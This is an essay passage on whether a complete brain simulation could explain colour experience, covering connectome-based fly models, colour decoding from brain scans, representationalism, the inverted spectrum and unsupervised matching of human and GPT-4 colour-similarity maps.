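Christenson and colleagues fitted their model to recordings of the cells it describes. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) modelled how flies detect motion, without fitting the model to any recordings. Their network has 45,669 neurons of 64 types, connected as in the fly. They assumed that neurons of the same type share the same properties, which left 734 unknown numbers instead of more than a million. They found values for these by training the network to estimate motion in film clips, then compared its neurons with the results of 26 earlier studies.

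The researchers trained 50 versions of the network and took the typical prediction of the ten best, which closely matched the known results. It was right about whether a cell responds more to light getting brighter or dimmer for all 32 cell types where the answer was known. The networks also identified the cells that detect the direction of motion. This required both the detailed wiring and the training. Networks with the right wiring but random values for the unknown numbers did badly on direction, and so did trained networks that had only the connections between cell types.

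The 50 versions did not all work in the same way, though. In living flies, a type of cell called T4c responds to upward motion. In one group of the trained networks, T4c also responded to upward motion, in another it responded to downward motion, and in a third it had no preferred direction. Their average errors on the task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357. The group that matched the fly had the lowest error, but the difference was so small that it would have been risky to conclude, without recordings from real flies, that this group was the right one.

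Mason McGill, one of the researchers, has since helped to extend the method to walking. Xu Yue (2026) reports in *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动*, a news article on a neuroscience conference in November, that the new model links the map of the nerve cord to 96 leg muscles and thousands of sensors. When the simulated fly turned left or right, neurons running from its brain to its nerve cord showed activity patterns like those in living flies. Activating these neurons while it walked forward made it turn.

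### The digital sphinx

If models with the same wiring and nearly the same score can differ inside, a model with entirely the wrong wiring might also score well. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) deliberately built a model with the wrong wiring by connecting the connectome of *C. elegans*, a tiny worm with no legs, to a simulated fly's body. The worm's network received the body's sensory signals. An artificial neural network between the worm's motor neurons and the fly's legs learned by trial and error to turn the worm's activity into leg movements.

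The creature walked very realistically. Its makers call it "biologically meaningless" and conclude that "behavioral fidelity is achievable without biological fidelity". The journal *eLife* judged the evidence solid but asked for more analysis and a better description of the methods. Still, one walking sphinx is enough to show that realistic walking can come from the wrong brain.

A model with the right wiring can mislead in a similar way. Muñoz Arias rebuilt a simulated fly that finds food by smell and found that its steering came from a rule its designers had written by hand. The nervous system contributed only one number, a measure of how attractive the smell was. The group that reported the original model had found that the fly failed when they scrambled its connections, which looks like good evidence that the wiring guided it. But with the attractiveness measure fixed at 1, the intact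 network reached an average of 23.5 of 32 food sources and a scrambled one reached 22.9.

To address the sphinx problem, Muñoz Arias used no trained network between the neurons and the muscles, and repeated the tests with shuffled wiring. This defence is reasonable for feeding and the leg reflex, where shuffling changed the results, but weaker for walking, which relied on an engineered controller.

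Suppose the only evidence for a simulation of the brain of the person looking at the blue patch is that it says "blue, a little darker than the sky". A model trained on recordings of the person talking about colours could say the same. Researchers should check whether the simulated cells respond like the person's own cells to lights that were not used to build the model. Interventions are a better test. Researchers could stimulate only the M cones in both the person and the simulation, or briefly disturb the same patch of cortex in each, and see whether both make the same errors. They should also scramble the simulated wiring, because if the simulation still names colours correctly, something else in the model is producing the names. Without checks like these, the simulation does not explain even the person's words, and there would be little point in asking whether it explains how blue looks.

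### The distance to a human brain

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, around half a million times as many as the fly's nervous system. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the largest piece of human brain mapped at the level of synapses by 2025 was about one cubic millimetre of cortex. It held some 16,000 cells, and people had fully checked 104 of its neurons. Images of a whole human brain at that resolution would fill at least two billion one-terabyte drives.

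Recording activity is harder still. No one had recorded more than 90% of an animal's individual neurons at once, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect physical limits to keep this out of reach in mammals for the foreseeable future. Present mapping methods also involve slicing up a dead brain, so they could not map this person's brain while the person went on looking at the patch. Computer simulations have approached the size of a human brain, but they use simplified neurons and mainly test what the hardware can handle.

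The fly models reproduce hue-selective cells. A complete simulation would also reproduce the causes of matching, naming and remembering a colour, and of a person's insistence that blue looks a certain way. These additions are all more causes and effects, so the argument can assume for the sake of discussion that the simulation is complete. This assumption also rules out the reply that neuroscience will account for the experience of blue once it has more data. Some property dualists would reject the assumption, because they expect a simulation of known physics to differ from the brain somewhere.

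The concession makes our intuitions less reliable. Anyone who finds it obvious that no simulation could explain the experience of blue is probably picturing something like the fly models, which have a few dozen cell types and a list of connection strengths. A complete simulation would model 86 billion neurons and could also explain why the person whose brain it simulates finds the question puzzling.

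## Reading colours from brain activity, and what the reading leaves out

Suppose the simulation is complete and a researcher wants to find the blue in it. Neuroscientists already have a method for real brains. They record activity while a person looks at various colours, and use the recordings to train a decoder, a program that learns which patterns of activity go with which colour. They then test the decoder on recordings not used in training and count how often it gets the colour right.

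Suppose a very simple decoder uses three sensors, whose average readings are 3, 1 and 2 when the person looks at blue, and 1, 3 and 2 when the person looks at green. The decoder stores these averages as templates. On a new trial the sensors read 6, 3 and 3. This pattern has a correlation of 0.87 with the blue template and −0.87 with the green one, so the decoder prints "blue". The new readings are higher overall than either template, but correlation ignores that. Real decoders work similarly, with far more measurements, most of them noisy. In the simulation, the researcher could use every neuron and would have no scanner noise.

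### Colours in a ring

Brouwer and Heeger (2009), in *Decoding and Reconstructing Color from Responses in Human Visual Cortex*, scanned five people with functional MRI, which tracks blood flow in small blocks of brain tissue called voxels. The people saw eight equally light colours, evenly spaced round a circle in CIELAB, a standard colour space designed so that colours an equal distance apart look about equally different. Meanwhile they did an unrelated task, watching a stream of letters and pressing a button whenever a black K followed a white one.

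With data from all five people combined, the decoder identified 93% of the colours from V1, the first visual area of the cortex. Guessing would have given 12.5%. It identified 73% from V4, the colour-selective area, and 32% from an area that responds mainly to motion. When the decoder used one person's data at a time, accuracy in V1 averaged only 56%. The average response of an area did not distinguish the colours, so the information lay in the pattern of responses across voxels.

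Decoding works best in V1, but V1's patterns are not arranged in the way the colours look. Brouwer and Heeger used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of patterns varies most, and plotted the eight colours along the top two. In V4 the colours formed a rough ring, with similar colours next to each other. A neighbouring area, VO1, gave a ring with one colour out of place. In V1, neighbouring patterns did not always belong to similar colours. The decoder did well there because the pattern for each colour was more consistent from run to run.

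A second test used colours that were missing from the training data. Brouwer and Heeger assumed that each voxel's response is a weighted sum of the outputs of six channels, tuned to hues 60 degrees apart. A channel's output is the squared cosine of the angle between its hue and the hue on the screen, or zero if the angle is more than 90 degrees. A hue that matches one channel's therefore gives 1 in that channel and 0.25 in each of its neighbours, while a hue midway between two channels gives 0.75 in both. Every hue has its own set of six outputs. After estimating the weights from the training data, the researcher can calculate the six outputs from a new voxel pattern and use them to estimate the hue, even if that hue was missing from the training data.

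With V4 this worked almost as well for the missing colours as for the others. With V1, accuracy fell from 81% to 45%. The pattern that orange produces in V1 does not lie halfway between the patterns for red and yellow. Brouwer and Heeger concluded that somewhere between V1 and V4 the brain transforms its colour signals into a form closer to colour space as people experience it. This fits well with the later scans by Ambati and colleagues, in which activity in and around V4 followed the similarity of hues.

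The contrast between V1 and V4 is a good reason to distrust decoding accuracy as a guide to what a brain area represents. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) argue against the usual inference, which they call the "decoder's dictum", that if researchers can decode information from a pattern, this is strong evidence that the pattern represents it. One difficulty is that the amount of information researchers find depends on the decoding method, as *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?* points out, and the rest of the brain may not use the same method. Only interventions on the simulated cells could settle whether it does.

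### A tenth of a second after the flash

Functional MRI is slow, whereas magnetoencephalography (MEG) records the magnetic fields of brain activity millisecond by millisecond. Isabelle Rosenthal and colleagues used MEG for their 2021 study *Color Space Geometry Uncovered with Magnetoencephalography*. Hermann, Singh and colleagues describe the recordings in detail in *Temporal dynamics of the neural representation of hue and luminance polarity* (2022). Eighteen people each saw spirals in eight colours, 500 times per colour, for 116 milliseconds at a time. The colours were pink, blue, green and orange, each in one version lighter than the grey background and one darker. The researchers kept 375 trials per colour, trained a decoder on 300 of them and tested it on the other 75, separately for each five-millisecond slice.

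*Temporal signatures of color are sufficient to decode color* (Battagliese, Ripsman and Conway, 2026) reports that colour decoding accuracy peaked at 51%, against a chance level of 12.5%, about 120 milliseconds after the spiral appeared. In the paper's own reanalysis, accuracy from a single sensor peaked at 32% on average, so the timing of the response carries some information about colour even without data on where it occurred.

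Rosenthal and colleagues were more interested in the geometry of the activity patterns than in decoding accuracy. They measured how similar the patterns were for each pair of colours and built a map from the results. Light and dark blue gave similar patterns, and people call both of them "blue". Light and dark orange, which people tend to call "yellow" and "brown", gave less similar ones. On this basis, NIH's *Envision color* (2020) suggests that people may have more names for warm colours because of how the brain processes colour, not because of language or culture. That is possible, but Retter and Webster note in *Color Vision* that nobody knows whether people experience colour this way because of the structure of the brain or of the visual environment.

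The researchers later corrected a processing error that had affected an average of 4.6% of each person's trials. According to the National Eye Institute's *The Geometry of the Neural Representation of Color*, the main conclusions still held. The evidence that reddish colours are easier to decode weakened, and there was no longer any evidence that colours which raise the S-cone signal, as blue does, are easier to decode than colours which lower it.

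People silently naming the colours to themselves can hardly account for the early peak. To test this, Rosenthal and colleagues also recorded responses to written colour words. A decoder trained on the words could identify the colours of the spirals, but only from activity long after the spiral appeared. Electrical recordings from the scalp also support a visual explanation. In *Decoding visual colour from scalp electroencephalography measurements*, the best evidence about colour came from the back of the head, on the side opposite the stimulus, where we would expect a visual response.

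### Predicting a colour from other people's brains

These decoders learned at least partly from the same people they were tested on. Bannert and Bartels (2025), in *Large-Scale Color Biases in the Retinotopic Functional Architecture Are Region Specific*, tried to predict the colour one person saw from patterns in other people's brains. Brains differ in their folds and in the exact layout of their visual areas, so the researchers first had to align them. They scanned 15 people watching black-and-white checkerboard patterns move across the visual field, which showed what part of the field each bit of tissue responds to. A statistical method then used these scans, without any colour data, to work out which activity in one brain corresponds to which activity in another.

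The same people then watched red, green and yellow rings at two levels of brightness. Bannert and Bartels trained a decoder on brain activity from 14 people and tested it on the fifteenth, repeating this until each person had been tested. It identified both the colour and the brightness significantly more often than chance. This is evidence against the idea that every brain has its own code for colour, although the study was small and did not test blue. Technology Networks' *Do We All See Red the Same Way?* adds that functional MRI measures activity over millimetres of tissue and may miss finer detail in how neurons respond.

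The decoder could work across brains because colour preferences vary with position in the visual field in much the same way in everyone. In one area, for instance, the tissue serving the centre of gaze tended to prefer yellow and the tissue serving the edges tended to prefer red. This regularity is useful for decoding, but it would be odd to say that yellow looks yellow because the tissue for the centre of gaze prefers it, and nobody has suggested this.

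Dolan (2025), in *Neuroscientists can now predict what color you're seeing*, quotes Bannert as saying, "We are not trying to solve the problem of color qualia". Bannert said that people's experiences might differ drastically even if their brain patterns were similar. In the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics' *The colors we perceive follow consistent brain codes in all humans* (2025), Bannert doubted that current methods could determine whether two people's experiences of a colour are identical. But even a careful researcher can blur the difference between similar brain patterns and similar experiences, as when Bannert told Dolan that "to their brains the same color looks in some sense similar". Brains don't look at colours, and the study found similarity in their patterns of activity.

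If a person's brain state fixes how a colour looks to them, as physicalists believe, then the more alike two people's brain states are, the more reason we have to think the colour looks alike to both. The decoder provides evidence that the states are similar, but the physicalist assumption needs support from elsewhere.

### Swapping the labels

An assistant could mix up the three-sensor decoder's files, so that 3, 1, 2 became the template for "green" and 1, 3, 2 the template for "blue". On the new trial, the decoder would calculate the same correlations as before but print "green". The readings would not reveal the mistake, so the researcher would have to check something else, such as the screen settings or what the person says.

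There are 40,320 ways (8 × 7 × … × 1) to assign eight colour names to the eight groups of trials, and the decoder sorts the trials into the same groups whichever way we choose. If similar colours must have neighbouring places on the ring in V4, only 16 ways remain, because we can turn the ring to any of eight positions and read it in either direction. Those who think that relations among colours determine how each one looks hope that a fuller map would leave only one.

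Brouwer and Heeger labelled each stimulus by its position in CIELAB, a colour space designed to fit the judgements of people with normal colour vision. One region of that space is called "blue" because things there look blue to people. So a successful decoder shows which brain state goes with the things people call "blue", but not why things look blue in that state rather than in another.

The swap by itself proves very little, since the names of colours are conventional and a wrong label is only a mistake. Someone could relabel a thermometer as well without making heat mysterious. But once the thermometer's labels are correct, nobody asks which temperature 20 degrees *really* is, whereas many people think a question of that kind remains about colour. Rapaport (2022), in *A Role for Qualia*, describes two people who look at a traffic light and agree that it is red, that it matches a fire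 engine and that it differs from the green light below. It seems possible that one of them has the quale that the other would call "green", and no experiment on what they say or do could detect this.

Functionalists deny that two people alike in functional organisation could experience colours differently. The decoder can't settle the dispute, because it would work equally well on both people if their brains responded alike to light, whatever the traffic light looked like to each of them. Label-swapping therefore doesn't establish that the simulation leaves something out, but it does show that if the simulation explains the quality of the experience, the explanation isn't in the decoder's output.

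### Nothing in the brain has to be blue

Part of the puzzle comes from expecting brain activity that represents blue to be blue itself. Philosophers distinguish a vehicle, the physical thing that does the representing, from its content, what it represents. The word "blue" on this page is a black vehicle whose content is the colour blue. Likewise, a pattern of firing cells can represent blue without being blue, and a surgeon who opened someone's skull and saw only pinkish grey tissue would learn nothing about what that tissue represents.

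Retter and Webster give a good example from spatial vision of the difference between vehicle and content. Far more neurons serve the centre of gaze than the edges of the visual field, so the brain's map of the field is badly distorted. Yet the world doesn't look squeezed at the edges, so we can't read the content directly from the shape of the vehicle.

The same caution applies to the ring in V4, which is a feature of the vehicle, the brain activity that represents the colours. Distances between patterns of activity are not distances between experiences, and a computer could store the coordinates of the eight colours in a plain list without arranging anything in a ring. The ring still has some value as evidence. People judge blue to be closer to purple than to yellow, these judgements have causes in the brain, and an area whose activity has the same arrangement is a reasonable place to look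 for those causes.

So if Porter's question "where's the blue?" asks for a blue thing in the head, there need not be one. Porter can accept this and ask about the content instead. But the printed word "blue" also represents blue, and no one thinks blue looks like anything to the ink. Anyone who says the blue is in the content therefore has to explain how a person's way of representing blue differs from the ink's.

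### Is the quality the property represented?

Representationalist philosophers such as Fred Dretske, in *Naturalizing the Mind* (1995), and Michael Tye, in *Ten Problems of Consciousness* (1995), answer that the quality of an experience is a matter of the properties it represents things as having. The person's visual state represents the patch as blue, and there is no second blue in the mind. One reason to believe this is that when the person tries to attend to the experience itself, they seem to find only the patch and its colour. Afterimages also fit up to a point, since on this view the bluish smudge on a white wall is represented but doesn't exist, like a unicorn in a story.

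The view needs an account of how a brain state comes to represent blue. On Dretske's account, a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating. A fuel gauge represents the amount of fuel because its designers gave it that function, and it still does so when it sticks and reads wrong. Evolution gave the states of the visual system their functions. On Tye's account, a state represents what it would track in normal conditions. Either account would let us correct the swapped labels without asking anybody what they see. If the state behind the readings 3, 1, 2 has the function of indicating blue things, then "green" is the wrong label for it.

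It also needs to separate the representations that make up experience from the rest. The Transmitter's *Cortical activity toggles between seen, unseen images* (2026) describes a preprint in which awareness of an image did not always coincide with the brain activity that tracked it. If the same is true of colour, a decoder could pick out a state that represents blue while the person sees no blue. For Tye, a representation is part of experience only if its content is ready for use in forming beliefs and desires. This is plausible, but a critic will ask why being ready for use should make a state feel like anything.

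The best-known objection is Ned Block's, from *Inverted Earth* (1990). Block imagined a planet where everything has the opposite colour to its counterpart here, so the sky is yellow and the grass is red. People there call their yellow sky "blue". One night, without your knowledge, scientists put colour-inverting lenses in your eyes and take you to this planet. When you wake, the lenses make the sky look just as it always did, and everyone agrees with you that it is "blue". At first you are mistaken, because your experience represents a yellow sky as blue. But after fifty years there, Block argued, your experience has come to represent the sky as yellow, since yellow things regularly cause it and you use the word "blue" as your neighbours do. The sky still looks the same to you. If so, the content of your experience has changed while its quality has not, and the two cannot be the same thing.

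On Dretske's account, evolution fixed the state's function long before the journey, and fifty years with lenses don't change it. The traveller is therefore wrong about the colour of the sky for the rest of their life. A representationalist who follows Tye can similarly say that a person wearing inverting lenses is not in normal conditions. If evolutionary history or normal conditions fix the content of the experience, the content never changed, and Block's case has no force against such a view.

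The reply is consistent, but many people find one of its consequences harder to believe than the view Block was defending, on which the quality of an experience depends on what is happening in the brain now. Donald Davidson imagined a lightning strike that by chance assembled an exact copy of a person out of other matter. The copy would have no evolutionary history, so none of its states would have a function. Dretske accepted that, on his view, the copy would therefore have no experiences, even while it admired the sky in the same words as the original.

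If Dretske is right, the person's state is an experience of blue partly because of facts about their ancestors, which a model of the causal relations inside the brain doesn't contain. Premise 2 of the argument would then be true but wouldn't threaten physicalism, because the missing part would be ordinary history that someone could write down and add to the model. If Block is right, adding the history wouldn't supply what is missing.

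Even with the history added, representationalism doesn't quite solve the representation problem. On this view, the patch looks blue because the person's state represents blue. But the main thing blue paints and blue pixels share is their effect on human cones, and someone could know exactly which surfaces have that effect and still not know what blue looks like. Porter's question can then be asked about the paint.

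### What a perfect decoder would establish

Suppose the researcher builds a decoder that uses the simulated activity alone to predict, without error, the shade the person will report for every patch, afterimage and imagined colour. We could then conclude that whenever the person reports a difference between two colours, there is also a difference in their brain. Physicalism requires this, and it could have turned out otherwise. If two experiences differed and no decoder with access to the whole brain could tell them apart, physicalists would be in serious trouble.

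The judge could also treat the decoder as a very good list that pairs types of brain state with colour names. A bridging law would have to summarise a list of this kind, whether we read the law as an identity or as a law of nature.

Horst's Martian scientist, who has never experienced colour, could build an equally accurate decoder using the numbers one to eight in place of colour names. To find out how colour number five looks, the Martian would have to ask a person, who could only say "blue" or point at the sky.

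## Testing whether relations among colours fix how each one looks

On the V4 ring, similarity left 16 ways of naming the eight colours. A map of the similarities among all the shades the person can see might leave only one. Some philosophers and scientists go further and propose that a colour quality is nothing but its place among all the others, so that looking blue consists in looking rather like purple, less like green, very unlike yellow, and so on. A complete simulation would contain the whole map, because it reproduces whatever causes the person's judgements of similarity. If the proposal is right, the simulation would therefore explain how the blue patch looks.

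John Locke described the challenge to this in 1689. Suppose a violet gives one man the experience that a marigold gives another, and vice versa. Both men learned their words from the same flowers, so both call violets "blue" and marigolds "yellow", and never misunderstand each other. Locke thought nobody could discover the difference, because "one Man's Mind could not pass into another Man's Body". Philosophers call this an inverted spectrum. The name is misleading, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inverted Qualia*, because only the experiences change places.

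If all of a person's colours could be swapped around without altering any similarity between them, then the relations among colours would not fix how any of them looks. Whether such a swap is possible is partly a mathematical question.

### Counting the relabellings

Kleiner (2020), in *Mathematical Models of Consciousness*, gives a way to count how much the relations leave open. Let d(x, y) be how different colours x and y look to a person. A relabelling s gives each colour the name of some colour, never using a name twice. It preserves the structure if

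d(s(x), s(y)) = d(x, y) for every pair of colours x and y.

Leaving every name unchanged always passes this test. If any other relabelling passes, the distances don't determine which colour is which, because every statement about them would still be true after the relabelling. Kleiner groups together all the names that a colour could acquire in this way. On this view, people can compare which group their experiences belong to, but not which colour within the group they experience. If blue and red share a group, there is still a fact about which one a person experiences, but ordinary scientific methods cannot establish it. In 1999 the psychologist Stephen Palmer described a similar limit on behavioural experiments, which he called the isomorphism constraint. Such experiments can show only that two people's experiences stand in the same relations.

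Four colours sit at the corners of a square in the order red, yellow, green, blue. Neighbours are 1 apart and opposite corners are 1.4 apart. If we move the names around while keeping the distances between them the same, "blue" can go to any of the four corners. "Yellow" must then go to the opposite corner, and the other two names can go either way round, which gives 4 × 2 = 8 relabellings.

Now suppose blue and red look a little more alike, at a distance of 0.8. The short side has to stay where it is, so the only possible change is to swap blue with red and yellow with green. If red and yellow are also slightly closer, at 0.9, this swap fails too, because it would replace them with blue and green, which are 1 apart.

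| Distances | Relabellings that fit | What "blue" could be |
|---|---|---|
| All sides 1 | 8 | Any of the four |
| Blue–red 0.8 | 2 | Blue or red |
| Blue–red 0.8, red–yellow 0.9 | 1 | Blue |

The swap that remains in the middle row is a familiar one. The forum post *inverting qualia with group theory* quotes a version of the inverted spectrum in which one person sees blood the way another sees the sea, because the red–green and yellow–blue axes of colour space have changed places.

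The perfect square poses another problem for the proposal because its four colours all have the same pattern of distances. If a quality were nothing but such a pattern, the four colours would be a single quality. A defender can answer that red and blue still differ because there is a distance between them. That distance makes them two colours, but it doesn't determine which one is blue. So the proposal works only if real colour space is asymmetrical.

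### How lopsided colour space is

Colours differ in hue, lightness and saturation (how vivid they are), and arranging them by all three produces an irregular solid. Yellows are most vivid when they are light, whereas blues and reds are most vivid when darker. If Locke's second man had blue and yellow swapped, he would say that the most vivid "blue" things were lighter than the most vivid "yellow" ones, and his neighbours would notice. People can also distinguish more steps of hue between blue and red than between yellow and green. Turning the hue circle halfway round would therefore make several bluish reds look the same yellowish green to him, and he would fail to tell apart some flowers that other people can.

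Palmer looked for inversions that avoid the problem with light yellows and found three: reversing red with green; reversing blue with yellow and black with white; and doing all of these at once. But these have problems too. Dark yellow looks like a different colour, brown, while dark blue still looks blue. The extra steps between blue and red would also reveal a red–green reversal. The philosopher C. L. Hardin emphasised these asymmetries. According to *Explaining Colour Phenomenology*, he and Austen Clark argue that they narrow the gap between the mental and the physical, because they are facts about how colours look that physiology can also explain.

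Defenders of the inverted spectrum reply that the details of human eyes shouldn't matter. Sydney Shoemaker pointed out that we know roughly what it would be like to see only black, white and greys, and supposed that reversing those would preserve every relation among them. Ned Block argued that there could be creatures much like us whose colours were symmetrical, and that a functionalist could hardly say that our experiences consist in functional organisation while theirs do not. David Hilbert and Mark Kalderon answer that every possible space of qualities must be asymmetrical, which would make Block's creatures impossible. If Block is right, the proposal fails as an account of colour qualities in general, though each human colour might still have a unique set of relations to the others.

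Another argument for inversion starts with a case Wittgenstein imagined, in which someone reports one morning that red things look blue and blue things look red. That seems possible, and we would believe them. Suppose the person then relearns the colour words and later forgets how things used to look. They now talk like everyone else, yet their colours still seem to be swapped. If that can happen to an adult, someone could presumably have swapped colours from birth.

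Daniel Dennett and others doubt the middle of this story, because a person who spontaneously calls blood "red" and remembers no change may have got the old colours back. The asymmetries are a problem here too, since forgetting the change would not restore the person's lost ability to tell some shades apart.

### People with swapped pigments

Nida-Rümelin (1996), in *Pseudonormal Vision*, argued that vision science predicts something like Locke's case. In one kind of red–green colour blindness, the L cones contain the pigment that normally belongs to the M cones, and in another, the M cones contain the L pigment. Different genes cause the two conditions, and someone who inherited both would have the pigments exchanged. Vision scientists call such people pseudonormal, and a 1974 estimate put their number at about 14 in every 10,000 males. They would tell colours apart perfectly well.

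If the wiring behind their cones is the usual kind, their L–M comparison has the opposite sign for every light, while the comparison with the S cones stays the same. On the theory Nida-Rümelin used, the sign of the L–M comparison decides whether something looks reddish or greenish. So ripe tomatoes would look green to these people, and they would have called that look "red" since childhood.

The philosopher Peter Ross notes in a reply that nobody knows whether anyone has swapped pigments. The theory is also out of date, because the L–M comparison is not a red–green process. Changing the sign of that comparison reflects every hue across the vertical axis on the graph of cone comparisons. With Manalansan and colleagues' figures, pure red moves from 350 to 190 degrees, close to blue-green, and pure green moves from 220 to 320, next to orange. Yellow-green hardly moves. The inversion would therefore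 be stranger than the one Nida-Rümelin described.

The swap might also be easier to detect. If the later stages of vision make orange look mixed and pure green unmixed, a pseudonormal person should say that some greens look like mixtures and that a certain orange does not. If people instead learn the difference between mixed and unmixed colours along with their colour words, the swap would stay hidden.

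Nida-Rümelin raised the same two possibilities by asking whether red and green sensations have different inborn effects on emotions and other mental states. If they do, careful psychologists could find the pseudonormal people. Otherwise, only an examination of the retina would. Nida-Rümelin considered this an empirical question, and concluded that a philosophical theory is less plausible if it declares the second possibility incoherent. The principle is reasonable, and Nida-Rümelin allowed that strong arguments might override it.

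A critic could define an L cone as any cone that responds best to long wavelengths. The pseudonormal person would then have ordinary cones in unusual places and would see tomatoes as red. Nida-Rümelin replied that this makes the same brain state an experience of red in one person and of green in another, although the only difference is which light caused it, and the brain has no access to that. Dretske, who held that a state's function determines what it represents, could accept this consequence, but anyone who thinks experience depends only on the present state of the brain could not.

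Somebody with complete simulations of both brains could see that they respond in opposite ways to the same tomato. To say which brain experiences red, that person would need either a premise about which response goes with red or an asymmetry further on in the brain that settles the question. So pseudonormal vision is a problem mainly for people who judge experience by everyday behaviour.

### Matching colour maps without labels

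Researchers usually compare two people's colour experiences by assuming that the same patch looks the same to both, then checking how well their similarity judgements agree. Locke questioned that assumption. In *Is my "red" your "red"?*, Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025) dropped it and asked whether a program could match colours between people using only their similarity judgements.

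The researchers tested 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 who were colour-blind, probably nearly all red–green. Each person saw pairs of coloured discs on their own screen for a quarter of a second and rated how different they looked. The 93 colours make 4,371 pairs, counting each colour with itself, too many for a 40-minute session, so nobody rated more than 162. The researchers pooled 75 ratings from each of 128 people into one map and made a second map from 128 others. They did this for 20 random pairs of groups.

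To compare two maps they used Gromov–Wasserstein optimal transport, which looks for the matching Γ that makes this sum as small as possible:

Σ (Dᵢⱼ − D′ₖₗ)² Γᵢₖ Γⱼₗ, over all i, j, k and l.

Here Dᵢⱼ is the distance between colours i and j in one group's map, and D′ₖₗ is the distance between colours k and l in the other's. Γᵢₖ is the weight the program gives to matching colour i in one map with colour k in the other, and the weights for each colour add up to the same total. The sum grows whenever the program matches a pair that looks very different to one group with a pair that looks alike to the other. The sum includes no information about which colours came from the same disc on the screen.

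Suppose two people have the same lopsided version of the square, with blue–red at 0.8 and red–yellow at 0.9. Matching every colour to itself gives a sum of 0. Swapping blue with red and yellow with green gives 0.0025, because only two of the six distances disagree, each by 0.1. Swapping just red and yellow gives 0.13, about fifty times as much. If the ratings were noisy, the program could easily choose the first swap by mistake but would be unlikely to choose the second. The method tests whether a map is close to symmetrical, which is more useful with real data than a test of exact symmetry.

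Kawakita and colleagues ran 200 searches for each pair of maps, kept the matching with the smallest sum, and only then looked at the labels. Their average results were as follows.

| Groups compared | Right colour is the best match | Right colour is in the top three | Right colour is in the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical with typical | 51% | 83% | 94% |
| Colour-blind with colour-blind | 57% | 87% | 95% |
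| Typical with colour-blind | 3.8% | 8.3% | 11.7% |
| Chance | 1.1% | 3.2% | 5.4% |

Between groups with typical vision, the program often picked a slightly wrong shade but seldom a very different one. If human colours had a mirror image that fitted as well as the original, the program should have chosen the mirror image about half the time, and its accuracy would have fallen sharply. Its accuracy stayed well above chance in all 20 comparisons. This is better evidence than the philosophers' list of asymmetries that each colour has its own place, although some of the asymmetry could come from the choice of colours. A set with more shades in one region than in its mirror image would be asymmetrical even if colour space were not.

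The program's failure to match the maps of typical and colour-blind groups was more surprising, because the two groups' ratings correlated at 0.66. Greenish and reddish colours lie close together in the colour-blind groups' maps, and Kawakita and colleagues think this local difference was probably enough to make the matching fail. Yellow might still look much the same to both groups, and so might blue, because a failure to match whole maps doesn't show that every colour looks different to a colour-blind person.

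Locke asked about two men, but these comparisons are between groups, and pooling the ratings of 128 people would hide one person with a very unusual map. Kawakita and colleagues estimated that aligning individuals would take more than 4,000 ratings from each person, and planned to collect full sets. Older data show that people differ in which light produces which colour on the map. Among 50 people with normal colour vision, the wavelength that looked pure green ranged from 490 to 520 nanometres, and a light 15 nanometres off a person's pure green looks distinctly bluish or yellowish to them. Two people can therefore see somewhat different greens when they look at the same lamp, even if they have the same colours available to them.

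Yusuke Moriguchi and colleagues, including some of the same researchers, used similarity judgements to compare young children with adults. They found only subtle differences with age and little difference between Japanese and Chinese children, according to BBC Science Focus' *We finally know whether people see colours differently, scientists say*, and they want to test people from more cultures. In Kyoto University's *Do you see what I see?* (2025), Moriguchi describes the work as a new way to investigate children's conscious experience scientifically. The findings suggest that the map of colour similarities is largely in place early in life. The further claim that colours look almost the same to children as to adults depends on the assumption that similar maps mean similar experiences.

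Kawakita and colleagues reject that inference. They treat matching maps as necessary but not sufficient for two people to have the same experiences. The University of Tokyo (2025), where several of them work, also said it is currently impossible to tell whether people see colours the same way.

### Language models have the map too

The group had good reason for caution. In an earlier paper, *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2024) compared the same human ratings with ratings from GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model. They gave GPT-4 no pictures, only the six-character codes that web designers use for colours, and asked how similar each pair was. The program matched 91.4% of GPT-4's colours to the right human ones, compared with 11.8% for its predecessor,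 GPT-3.5. GPT-4's match was better than the average match between two human groups, but the researchers had pooled the ratings of all 426 people for the comparison with GPT-4, which makes a less noisy map.

The philosopher Keith Allen, in *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*, uses language models to argue against inferring that experiences are the same because their structure is the same. The models' ratings don't justify concluding that they have conscious experiences of colour. Allen also stresses that the relations among colours are interconnected. If one person's red differs from another's, all of that person's other colours may differ too, and the overall pattern can still be the same. An experiment that compares only patterns would miss this difference.

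A supporter of the proposal could reply that GPT-4 learned from human writing, so its ratings may be a copy of human judgements. That would explain the match, but a copy has the structure too, so the reply does not help the claim that having the structure is enough for having the quality.

Another difficulty, raised by work on vision models, is that there may be no single map. Igali and Shamoi (2026), in *Beyond Color Geometry*, tested eleven image-processing networks against a model of how 2,496 people name colours, in which a shade can be partly red and partly dark red. The networks that agreed best, with scores of about 0.67, had learned by filling in hidden parts of pictures. The best of the others scored 0.58, and the gap remained after the researchers allowed for ordinary distances in colour space. Igali and Shamoi also describe a study by Wickramanayaka and Oizumi, who used the Gromov–Wasserstein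 method to compare sixteen networks with human similarity ratings. There the closest match was CLIP, a network trained to pair images with captions. So which network is most human-like may depend on whether we ask people to name colours or to compare them.

The GPT-4 study contains an even clearer example. Distances in CIELAB correlated at 0.71 with people's ratings, yet the program matched only 4.3% of the colours. CIELAB and the map based on people's ratings are both meant to capture how different colours look. If a colour's quality is its place on a map, the theory has to specify which map. A complete simulation could generate all of them, but it would not show which one to use.

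### Newman's objection

The mathematician Max Newman raised a more general problem in 1928. Bertrand Russell had argued that our knowledge of the physical world, apart from our own experiences, is only knowledge of its structure. Newman replied that this would be almost no knowledge at all, because given enough objects, we can always find relations among them with any structure we like.

For example, we could number 93 pebbles and define the "distance" between any two as the rating people gave to the colours with the same numbers. The pebbles would then have the structure of human colour, including every asymmetry, but no pebble would look blue to another. A structure can be unique in Kleiner's sense, meaning that no other relabelling fits, and still be shared by countless different sets of things.

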